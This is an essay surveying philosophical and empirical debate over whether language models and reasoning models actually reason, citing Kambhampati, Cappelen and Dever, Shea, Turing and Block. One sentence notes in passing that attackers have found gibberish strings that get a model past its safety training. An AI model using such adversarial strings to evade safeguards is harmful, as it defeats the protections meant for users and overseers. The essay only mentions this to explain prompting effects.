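Any language model predicts likely text, but that doesn't explain how one gets an answer right when the answer wasn't in its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a hypothesis about this. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) called language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, traditionally by counting which words followed them in a body of text. He reckoned the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3001-gram model.

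Simple counting would be useless at that length, because hardly any passage of 3,000 words occurs twice. Kambhampati therefore calls what the model does "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, while a language model reconstructs something like its training text word by word, mixing pieces from many places. He thinks this explains both why models can write something new and why they make things up.

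It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it reasoned or retrieved them. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may have tested analytical skill when it was first asked but now mostly tests whether the candidate has read lists of interview questions. His group tried to distinguish the two by giving GPT-4 planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's score fell sharply, although the logic was the same and ordinary planning programs could still solve the problems. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but the evidence is about a model from 2023.

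He also thinks that people mistake knowledge about planning for planning. A model asked for a wedding plan can list sensible tasks, such as booking a venue and ordering food. For the plan to be executable, its steps also must not interfere with one another. He argues that the human user often fixes these conflicts by prompting the model again until the plan works, and she may not notice how much of the planning she has done.

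In 2024, Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason. In a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compared their intermediate tokens to the words people mumble to jog their memory. The words themselves hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. On this view, a model that writes "27 × 10 + 27 × 4" when asked for 27 × 14 would be making its text resemble worked sums in the training data, most of which end correctly. This would make the right answer more likely, but the model wouldn't be deriving it from the steps.

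A proponent of this view finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that is much harder than guessing the answer for a system trained to predict text. The proponent can also explain why reasoning models have improved so steadily at mathematics and programming, where developers can train them on checked answers. On this view, a model only has to imitate the steps well enough to reach an answer that works, and it earns the reward.

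The unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in May 2026, is a harder case for Kambhampati. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kambhampati doesn't belittle the result, and told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times". No model could have retrieved the whole solution, because nobody had written it. If the model retrieved anything, it retrieved many known ideas and combined them into a valid argument. Mathematicians do much of their work this way too, so if retrieval can achieve this much, it differs less from reasoning.

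The contrast holds only if the hypothesis predicts failures. A model that stitches together familiar steps should do worse as problems get longer or stranger, even if the solution method stays the same. Kambhampati expects this and describes an "inference horizon", a limit on how far a model can follow steps, which he thinks Apple researchers exposed in 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied in the same article that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

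### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that "thoughts" is the wrong name for intermediate tokens if they only help the model retrieve what it has already learned.

DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its model R1, which wrote "aha" partway through a solution as if it had suddenly realised something. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in her mind. Kambhampati and colleagues object that R1 has no internal state that could change in this way, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only because the text is one token longer. They are right about the mechanism, but if the text contained a mistake and the network's computation registered it, that could be what made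 "aha" likely. Finding out would require looking inside the network.

Their main evidence is that nonsensical tokens can help as much as sensible ones. In their maze experiments, models trained on traces from other mazes solved at least as many problems as models trained on the correct traces. They also fine-tuned existing models on questions with correct answers and either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better.

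Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that length shows effort. R1's reasoning traces grew longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the growth to the training method, which divides the reward for a right answer equally among all the tokens in an attempt. By their analysis, this favours longer attempts.

The steps that help a model also differ from those that help a reader. In studies, people rated R1's long, meandering traces the least interpretable, yet those traces were the most useful for training other models. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate tokens. When DeepSeek retrained it to write more readably, it became less accurate.

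Kambhampati and colleagues worry most about misplaced trust. In their experiment, participants couldn't check a model's answers themselves. Those who saw the model's trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than those who saw only the answer.

As an alternative, they suggest treating intermediate tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA such that:

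P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Adding text to a prompt can make a model more likely to solve a task, even if the text makes no sense to anyone. For example, attackers have found strings of gibberish that get a model past its safety training when added to a request.

The proposal, which they call speculative, is also compatible with ordinary reasoning. "27 × 10 = 270 and 27 × 4 = 108" satisfies the inequality too, and it may do so because 270 and 108 add up to 378. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the tokens lead to the solution in a logical way, "other than just changing the conditional distribution of the next token". But tokens can affect a language model's answer only by changing that distribution, just as a premise can affect a person's conclusion only by changing something in her brain. The relevant question is whether the change depends on what the steps state, and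 for the models trained on swapped traces, it apparently didn't.

Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, and they don't object to research into how. They exclude the summaries that companies show to users, and the commands that agents send to other software, which that software has to be able to interpret. They say that intermediate tokens can make sense but needn't, so users should have the answer itself checked rather than judge it by the tokens. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that the model reasons somewhere in its layers.

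The group cites McDermott (1976), *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which calls names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics". Programmers choose such names to describe what they hope the code does, and McDermott warned that a programmer who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". The danger is arguably greater with intermediate tokens. A main loop called UNDERSTAND still looked like code, but a trace called a thought is full of phrases such as "wait a minute", which make the name seem accurate.

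But McDermott's warning applies to unflattering names as well. Naming the loop PARROT would have proved no more than naming it UNDERSTAND. "Retrieval" and "pattern matching" are both hypotheses about how the model works. Kambhampati and colleagues offer "derivational trace" as a neutral term, but even that suggests that the model derives its answer, which they doubt.

### What "only" leaves out

Millière and Buckner accuse many critics of a "redescription fallacy", a name they introduced in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have an ability because its workings can be described in plainer terms. They compare this to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it's a collection of hammers striking strings. By the same logic, brains couldn't think, because they are collections of firing neurons. The argument works only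 if the critic also shows that such a system can't have the ability.

They find two mistakes in the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens". The first is treating the training objective as a full description of what the trained system does. The objective is the same whether the network memorises the answer to 27 × 14 or learns to multiply.

The second mistake is to ignore the training that follows pretraining, which changes the meaning of "likely". For a base model, likely text is roughly the sort of text that people write. Training on checked answers then makes successful attempts more probable, even if such text is rare on the web. The model's probabilities no longer estimate how often anything occurs in a body of text, so saying that it "predicts likely text" means only that it writes what it is likely to write. Højer's description of a language model as yielding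 the most likely next token given a corpus fits a base model but not a reasoning model.

Grzankowski and colleagues ask why critics say that a model just predicts tokens, and not that it just does arithmetic, since only arithmetic underlies the predictions. Their answer is that training adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens, which made prediction the system's function. But later training adjusted the predictor until it answered questions, so they argue that its function has changed again, by the same reasoning. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer added colours and moulds for children. By contrast, they still count WD-40 as just a water displacer. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have reworked it for lubrication.

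They also imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first answers questions about pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly. Explaining the difference requires describing what each network has learned about how words and sentences go together.

These are good reasons to drop the word "only". They don't show that language models reason, because a system's history can explain what its function is without explaining how it performs that function. A system whose function is to answer questions could still do it by approximate retrieval.

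### Computers are Markov chains too

The Markov argument has a similar weakness, because a system can be a finite Markov chain and still be logical. A computer with finite memory has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on its present state and any new input. When it runs without new input, it is a Markov chain in which every probability is 0 or 1. This is true even of a laptop running a program that checks proofs, which is logical and systematic. The example from Zekri and colleagues shows the same thing on a small scale. They generated a string of digits by a rule in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. The process is a Markov chain, and it follows its rule without exception.

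Højer's description is more specific than "finite memory", because the state in his chain is the visible text. *Transformers as Markov processes* quotes the observation that some finite-state processes don't fit this pattern exactly. For example, a machine might print 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in runs of even length. It only has to keep track of whether the current run is odd or even so far. But if the last thousand digits are all 1s, someone who sees only those digits can't tell whether a 0 may come next. A standard language model has no hidden memory of this kind, so it must recover whatever it needs later from the text.

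This is a limitation, but it doesn't make a system illogical. If the proof checker printed its whole memory after every step, anyone who could see enough of the printed text could predict its output from that text alone, and its proofs would be as sound as before. A language model that writes 270 and 108 into its text is similarly recording its intermediate results where a reader can see them.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proved a much stronger result, that one of Meta's Llama 4 models can in principle run any algorithm by generating text token by token. The proof uses a simple kind of computer that reads the first two symbols of a string, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols to the end, and moves along by one. With the right 1,857 rules, such a computer can run any algorithm, and the paper gives a prompt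 that made the Llama model carry out all 1,857 correctly. So if any computer program could reason, a language model could in principle run that program.

The result needs software that lets the string grow without limit and slides the model's window along it, so the whole system is no longer a finite chain. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result with networks whose weights were random, after training a code to translate symbols into and out of the network. An untrained network can't answer questions sensibly, so the fact that a model could run any algorithm is no evidence that it runs a good one when someone asks it to multiply 27 by 14.

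Højer could reply that he meant the Markov description as an illustration, and that a proof checker differs from a language model because programmers wrote the rules of logic into it. Its ε and δ are therefore 0 for every input, while a language model has only learned approximate regularities. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the Markov kernel. It depends on requiring a guarantee, which people can't give either. Højer himself cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that rewording a choice shouldn't change a rational person's decision, but in their best-known experiments rewording did change people's decisions. If reasoning required ε and δ to be 0, hardly anyone would reason. If small values are enough, whether a given model reasons depends on how small they are and what process in the network keeps them small.

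## The view that reasoning is a matter of what the system does

People break the rules of logic fairly often and still count as reasoners because of what they can do most of the time. Many philosophers and AI researchers would judge language models the same way, but they disagree about what to look at. Some look at performance, meaning which problems a system solves and how it responds when someone changes the question or points out a mistake. Others look at the computation that produces the answers. Ned Block's imaginary machine shows why the choice matters, since it converses perfectly but only ever looks up replies in a database.

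### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that this ability can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking out loud, and it sometimes finds a mistake and tries another way. It gains information from its own text as it does this, whereas a parrot learns nothing from hearing itself say "red". Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited earlier language models but does not suit reasoning models.

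Children also learn to reason partly by copying others. A pupil can do long division correctly for years, or even for life, without understanding why the method works. Kempt and Lavie conclude that understanding is useful for some reasoning but optional.

They claim less than their title suggests. They say simulated reasoning is only part of what people do when they reason. It is brittle, it lacks common sense, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also consider a bolder interpretation, that the written steps express a logical process already happening inside the network, but so far they see little reason to believe it. They would rather ask whether a model reasons as well as people do than whether it reasons in the same way.

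The argument's weak point is its definition, which would cover a pocket calculator that produces 378 if it didn't include the phrase "intellectual capacity". But deciding which capacities are intellectual is close to answering the original question. The argument also assumes that the model uses the steps it writes. In Kambhampati's maze experiments, models trained on traces from the wrong mazes did at least as well as models trained on the correct traces. Even if those models solved the mazes, they didn't do it by imitating someone who thinks a maze through.

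### Storms and sums

A common objection is that simulating something isn't the same as doing it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. The usual reply is that a program that simulates addition really does add. If it simulates a clerk adding 270 and 108, it gets 378, which is the actual sum.

A computer simulation of a storm is not a storm, because a storm consists of moving air and water and the program contains only numbers that stand for them. Addition takes numbers and gives back a number, so anything that reliably produces correct sums, such as 378 from 270 and 108, is adding. Reasoning from stated premises to a stated conclusion looks more like addition than like a storm, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what produced it.

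But a simulation can reproduce either how an activity looks or what it achieves. An actor who copies a proof from a script onto a blackboard reproduces how it looks. The proof is real, but the actor hasn't proved anything, and he is stuck if someone changes the problem. The program that simulates the clerk reproduces what the clerk achieves, so it works for new numbers. Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning models as simulating the way people put their reasoning into words, which makes the models sound like the actor. The best reason to compare them with the clerk is that they also solve problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

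The analogy is therefore a reply to the claim that a simulation can never be the real thing, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning is like addition in every relevant respect. For someone who accepts Boghossian's taking condition, a system that draws conclusions without taking anything to support them isn't reasoning, just as a storm without water isn't a storm.

### Reasoning "like a human would"

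Bubeck, of OpenAI, goes further than Kempt and Lavie. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the company's model had help from software such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, when it solved the unit distance problem. He said that "the model is reasoning like a human would", that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that anyone could look at the chain of thought OpenAI had released. But OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with Codex, another of the company's models. The summary is good evidence of the argument the model found, but much weaker evidence of how the model found it.

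Bubeck also told the magazine that talking about what the models can do is more productive than qualifying it with how they do it. This is sensible for a mathematician who wants a proof, because she can check it without knowing where it came from. But "like a human would" describes how the model works, and results alone can't support that. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute-force search, and few people now take its victory as evidence that it considered moves as Kasparov did.

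### The argument from ordinary descriptions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't start from difficult problems at all. They begin with things any user might say. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and tells her that it's Paris. Someone else corrects it about who wrote a book, and it admits its mistake. Cappelen and Dever treat these as plain observations, like the observation that a colleague has answered a question. They then add a series of connections:

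- Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about the topic, and it believes what it knows.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, so it has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and choose answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with a mind much like ours. They treat answers as evidence of knowledge, as teachers do when they set exams, but don't claim that knowing the capital of France consists in answering questions about it. They imagine a man called Adam, who accepts that the model Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They argue that Adam then can't explain why the answer was correct and has no reason to rely on Claude for the capital of Portugal.

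A critic can avoid Adam's awkward position by rejecting the observations instead. People readily apply mental words to machines. Kempt and Lavie recall that early owners of personal computers said the machine was "thinking" when the hard drive made a noise. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that anthropomorphic assumptions shape people's judgements about chatbots. It also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories have such assumptions built in, so a critic who rejects the observations because of one of those theories may be relying on anthropomorphic assumptions too.

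Cappelen and Dever deny that people who say ChatGPT understands are speaking loosely or pretending, but they don't trust every such description. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever exclude ELIZA because its abilities were narrow and inflexible, while a language model responds to fine details across an enormous range of subjects. This is a good reason, but nobody can observe that flexibility and range in a single exchange about Paris. Establishing them takes a lot of varied testing, so the case for the model's mind depends more on the tests than on what users naturally say.

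### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but he was stopping when his trainer's posture changed at the right number. Kambhampati has compared language models to Hans because an answer can be right without coming from the ability it seems to show. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. She acknowledged that the reason matters less for some purposes. Nobody knows which statistical associations AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, relies on, but they seem to work.

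Cappelen and Dever reply with a character they call Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching his audience's reactions. He starts to draw a line, sees their eyes light up, and finishes it. He proves small results this way, then uses them to prove larger ones. They suggest that at some point he is a mathematician with an odd method. Similarly, recalling approximately how people talk about plans could be one way of planning.

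We could object that the audience knows the mathematics and that Clever Mathematician would be helpless alone in his study. Bubeck's remark about Lean carries some weight here. A model that solves a problem with no checker and no user to prompt it isn't getting the answer from anyone's reactions. It might still rely on a shortcut, such as a superficial feature that usually goes with the right answer. A shortcut is a wrong reason because it stops working when the feature and the answer no longer go together. An odd method that keeps working on new problems is a better candidate for reasoning, even if no person would use it.

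### Experience and theories of causes

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, think that language models lack something that good performance on text can't make up for. They compare a child, who hears about 20,000 words a day, or some 36.5 million in her first five years, with the models of early 2024, which developers trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The models learn which words tend to occur together, and Felin and Holweg call this learning backward-looking and largely imitative. In their view, people form theories about what causes what and test them by acting on the world.

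Felin and Holweg's main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before anyone had built a working aeroplane, a forecast based on past attempts would have been discouraging. But some people had a theory of how a machine could fly, and they used it to decide what to build and test, which produced new data. Felin and Holweg call this gap between what people believe and what the existing data support a "data-belief asymmetry".

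As Kempt and Lavie reconstruct the objection, a system with no experience of the world can't form expectations about causes, and so can't strictly deduce anything. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A reader who has never seen rain can still conclude from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" that the streets are wet, though experience would help her judge whether the first premise is true.

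Cappelen and Dever also dispute that models are cut off from the world. Rain affects the people who see it, those people write about it, and developers train models on what they write. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to Antarctica. They add a general rule of fairness that before we require something of a language model, we should check that every human who can think has it. People differ greatly in what they can perceive, and those differences don't stop them from thinking.

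The point about theories is harder to answer. Kempt and Lavie reply that people mostly reason from habit and experience, not as Newton did. This is true, but Felin and Holweg are interested in what human reasoning achieves at its best. Later events are stronger evidence against their argument. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem was new, so a system that learns by prediction isn't limited to imitation. Coding agents also act on the world to get new data, to a modest extent, when they run tests. The remaining question is whether these abilities extend to sticking with a theory that the existing evidence seems to contradict, and working out which experiment would vindicate it.

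### Shea on two kinds of computation

Most of these arguments are ultimately about how a system would perform on untested cases. Its performance on them depends on how it computes, so some philosophers define reasoning, or part of it, by the kind of computation involved.

Much of this discussion now uses a distinction from Shea (2023), *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. A computational step takes some representations as input and produces others. Shea calls the step faithful if true inputs guarantee a true output or make one likely. Steps can be faithful for very different reasons.

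A network that labels photographs might map one group of images to "train" and another to "cherry". The step from image to label "train" is faithful only because those particular images tend to show trains and that particular label means "train". We can't learn how the network should handle cherries from how it handles trains. Shea calls this content-specific computation. The argument "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" uses a procedure that would also work for penguins and swimming, because its correctness doesn't depend on anything about sparrows. This is content-general computation, or "non-content-specific" in Shea's wording. It doesn't require algebraic symbols like x, since the argument is about Abe throughout.

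Content-specific steps are fast once the network has learned them, but it has to learn an enormous number of them. Shea used GPT-3 to illustrate this style and took its 175 billion weights as a sign of how much such a network has to learn. Content-general steps extend to new cases immediately but can take more processing. Shea thinks human concepts are so useful because they take part in both kinds of step. The concept of a dog lets someone recognise a dog at a glance and also reason about dogs by rules that apply to anything.

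Shea applies his distinction only to the patterns of activity that represent trains, sparrows or rain. If it applied to the underlying arithmetic, every neural network would count as content-general, because they all multiply and add numbers in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. Shea also notes that a network can learn content-general procedures without anyone building them in.

### Bare inferential transitions

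Content-general computation is probably too broad to be the whole of reasoning, because a pocket calculator does it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, have a narrower proposal. They want to know what separates a quick, unconscious inference from a quick, unconscious association, and they describe a basic kind of inference called a bare inferential transition. A step from one state to another counts as one under three conditions:

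1. Both states are "discursive", which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides correctly into words and phrases, and dividing it into "Bana" and "nas a" would be a mistake. A picture of a banana has no correct division, because any piece of it is still a picture of something.
2. The system has a logical rule built into it, and the step happens because the parts of the two states fit the rule.
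3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The rule has to be a logical one. A machine that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would follow a rule, but the rule would be about rain. To follow a logical rule, the system only has to work so that, other things being equal, states that fit the "if" part of the rule lead to states that fit the "then" part. It doesn't need to represent the rule, which is how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the Tortoise's regress.

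They cite an experiment that suggests people do this without being aware of it. Participants read a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to notice. This made the participants readier for "q". Flashing "q" didn't make them readier for "p", although the statement had brought both to mind. An association between the two would probably have worked in both directions, while modus ponens works in only one.

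### Buckner's lower bound

Cameron Buckner wanted a standard for inference that some animals could meet, even if they have nothing like sentences in their heads. As Millière and Buckner summarise his 2019 proposal, it sets a "lower bound" for inference. The representations can resemble maps or models, and the procedures can be rules of thumb suited to the animal's surroundings. An animal might choose an unfamiliar fruit because it resembles, in the right respects, fruits that were good to eat. To meet this standard, a language model would have to follow procedures that are sensitive to structure and carry over to new cases, and not merely reproduce memorised pairs.

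*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) goes further and places association and inference on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. The continuum runs from merely causal steps to a person's conscious, verbal inferences. This fits the variety of animal behaviour well. It also means that whether a language model reasons may have no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies how far along the continuum a system has to be to count as reasoning.

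### One argument and three standards

Suppose three networks all correctly complete the familiar argument about rain and wet streets. The differences between them are easier to see with an argument whose subject matter doesn't suggest the answer, such as "If the lamp is blue, the door is locked. The lamp is blue. So the door is".

The pairing network has learned that "wet" tends to follow mentions of rain and streets, but nothing about lamps and locks, so its answer here is a guess.

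The similarity network compares the second sentence with the condition after "if". The closer the match, the more the network raises the probability of whatever followed the condition. It outputs "locked", and it would work equally well with any other subject. But if the second sentence said that the lamp was turquoise, the network would still raise the probability of "locked", although nothing would follow logically.

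The rule network represents the condition and the consequence as separate parts with different roles. When a statement matches the condition, the network produces the consequence. It draws no conclusion from a statement that the lamp is turquoise, and it doesn't conclude that the lamp is blue if the second sentence says that the door is locked.

| | Content-general computation | Bare inferential transition | Buckner's lower bound |
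|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing network | No | No | No |
| Similarity network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule network | Yes | Yes, if its parts work like those of a sentence | Yes |

All three networks would answer every question correctly on a test about rain. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the subject of the test, then the closeness of the match, then the direction of the argument. Even then, a very good similarity network might give the same answers as a rule network, so researchers also have to examine how the network produces its answers. Millière and Buckner think that transformers trained on formal tasks can learn computations that at least approximate bare inferential transitions.

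Defining reasoning by computation alone is difficult because a proof checker works on formulas with sentence-like parts and follows built-in logical rules, yet few people would say that it reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can exclude it because their account is about steps between thoughts, and they assume that the states involved are mental representations. On their account, showing that a language model reasons would require finding the right kind of step inside it and also showing that the states this step connects represent something, such as lamps or doors.

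### When logic conflicts with belief

If reasoning had to work the same way whatever the subject matter, people would often fail to reason too. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The same pattern would lead to the conclusion that horses are flowers, since horses need water. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical performance a content effect.

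The best-known example is the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason invented. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. To check the rule, you have to turn over A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Most people get this wrong. But most people get a version with the same logic right, in which the rule is that beer drinkers must be of legal age and the cards show beer, cola, 30 and 15. They check the beer drinker and the fifteen-year-old.

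In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on syllogisms, Wason's task and simpler questions about what follows from a sentence. According to Millière and Buckner, the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable, and tended to give the believable answer when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

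Shea's distinction suggests an explanation for people, in which a general procedure operates alongside content-specific associations that sometimes override it. Millière and Buckner mention evidence of something similar in language models, where world knowledge from elsewhere in the network can override a general circuit for syllogisms.

People can sometimes judge an argument's logic without being swayed by its content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a study in which participants read modus ponens arguments, some with absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy. They were quicker to judge whether a conclusion followed than whether it was believable, and an absurd conclusion hardly affected their judgements of the logic. Belief seems to interfere much less with simple modus ponens than with syllogisms or Wason's cards. A model that rejected a modus ponens argument because its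 conclusion was unbelievable would therefore be making a less human mistake than one that wrongly accepted the argument about roses.

### What errors can show

Critics often cite strange mistakes to argue that language models never reason. Millière and Buckner note that models that solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Cappelen and Dever describe a puzzle in which a farmer has to get a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When they changed the puzzle so that the boat could hold everything at once, ChatGPT still gave a long series of crossings.

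Proponents of this view reply that people fail in similar ways. An eight-year-old may contradict herself, make things up, or answer a question about state capitals by saying that she has been in a helicopter, but nobody concludes that she can't think. They argue that a model doesn't have to be more reliable than she is to count as a thinker.

The better version of the critics' argument is about which mistakes a system makes. If someone adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975, which is ten too few, we still think she can add. If she says that 1 and 1 make 3, we begin to doubt it. Cappelen and Dever answer that what is easy for us may not be easy for a language model, because evolution shaped us and training shaped the model. People reliably see a hollow mask as a face that bulges outwards, because their vision developed in a world where faces bulge outwards. The illusion shows something about how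 people see, but nobody takes it as evidence that they can't see.

When Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT to read the farmer puzzle carefully and not assume that it was a familiar one, it answered that the farmer should put everything in the boat at once. They compare the model to a student who reads too quickly. The result suggests that the model could solve the puzzle, but a defender of approximate retrieval can also explain it, because the added instruction makes the standard solution a less likely continuation.

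If every mistake can be excused, though, no evidence could count against the claim that a system reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view also carries this risk, since they allow that a mind could have a built-in rule and rarely follow it. They limit the risk by requiring a cause for each lapse, such as interference from another system or a fault at a lower level.

Content effects are a useful example because they identify a specific cause of error. If belief is interfering with a general procedure, mistakes should cluster where belief and logic conflict and be rare when the subject is neutral. If a model did just as badly on lamps and doors, interference from belief would not explain its mistakes. Some successes are also less impressive, because when the logical answer is also the believable one, the pairing network gets it right without using logic.

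Making the same mistakes as people also doesn't show that a model reasons as people do. Developers train models on what people write, including their bad arguments, so a model that had only learned to imitate human answers would also fall for the argument about roses. It would have far fewer human answers to imitate for an argument about a blue lamp and a locked door.

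## Whether being built to reason makes the reasoning the designers'

We don't give a pocket calculator credit for its answers, because the engineers who designed it knew how to multiply and arranged its circuits to follow a method they understood. A reasoning model's developers likewise wanted it to write out steps and trained it until it did, so any reasoning seems to belong to them. This objection concerns who should get credit for the reasoning, so it could apply whatever kind of computation the model performs, even if every step were valid.

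### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The objection is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In a passage that the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quotes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On her account, people supply the method and the machine carries it out, but people don't need to know the answer beforehand. She pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula that nobody had ever worked out.

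Turing argued that a machine might one day pass for a person in a typed conversation. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark described the machine she knew and didn't rule out one that learns. Some people said that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing replied that nobody could be certain his own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

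Others said that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. Surprise is weak evidence of originality. Turing had written a short program for a computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict its results for new numbers from its earlier ones. The results would surprise anyone who hadn't seen the program's rules, but the program only did what he had ordered.

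Turing's better point is that people think machines can't surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, there would be "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". But working out consequences is a large part of reasoning. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic still has to work out 27 × 14. So even if people put all the premises and rules into a machine, the work of getting from them to a conclusion might still be the machine's.

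Turing also thought people needn't supply the method. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might program a machine to pass his test. To save time, he suggested building something like a child's mind and teaching it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. Training a language model on checked answers uses the same idea. Turing taught one such child machine a few things, but didn't consider the experiment really successful.

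Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and thought this made Lovelace's remark look strange. An experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe supports him. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data. With more training, it developed a general method, which placed the numbers around a circle and added them there. Nobody had told it to use this method, and the researchers had to analyse its internal calculations to discover it.

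Lovelace's remark therefore doesn't fit language models the way it fits calculators. OpenAI's staff knew how to order the training, but they couldn't have ordered a solution to the unit distance problem, because nobody had one. At most, they ordered it indirectly, by ordering training that led to it. That doesn't make the reasoning theirs, just as parents don't do a child's arithmetic by sending her to school.

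### Block's lookup machine

The objection is much more convincing when the designers have worked out the answers as well as the method. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined such a machine. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

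Block roughly estimated that there would be 10^1500 possible strings of sentences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't matter for his purpose, because he wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to do that. His machine has that capacity, but he writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers".

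If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His moves are not evidence of his own intelligence, because they are the grandmasters' moves. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, but even if he is right, a programmer still thought of the pun.

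Block himself rejected extending his verdict to every machine that people design. He expected people who make an intelligent machine to give it general ways of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. For Block, then, whether the intelligence belongs to the machine depends on whether its designers put in the answers or a means of finding them.

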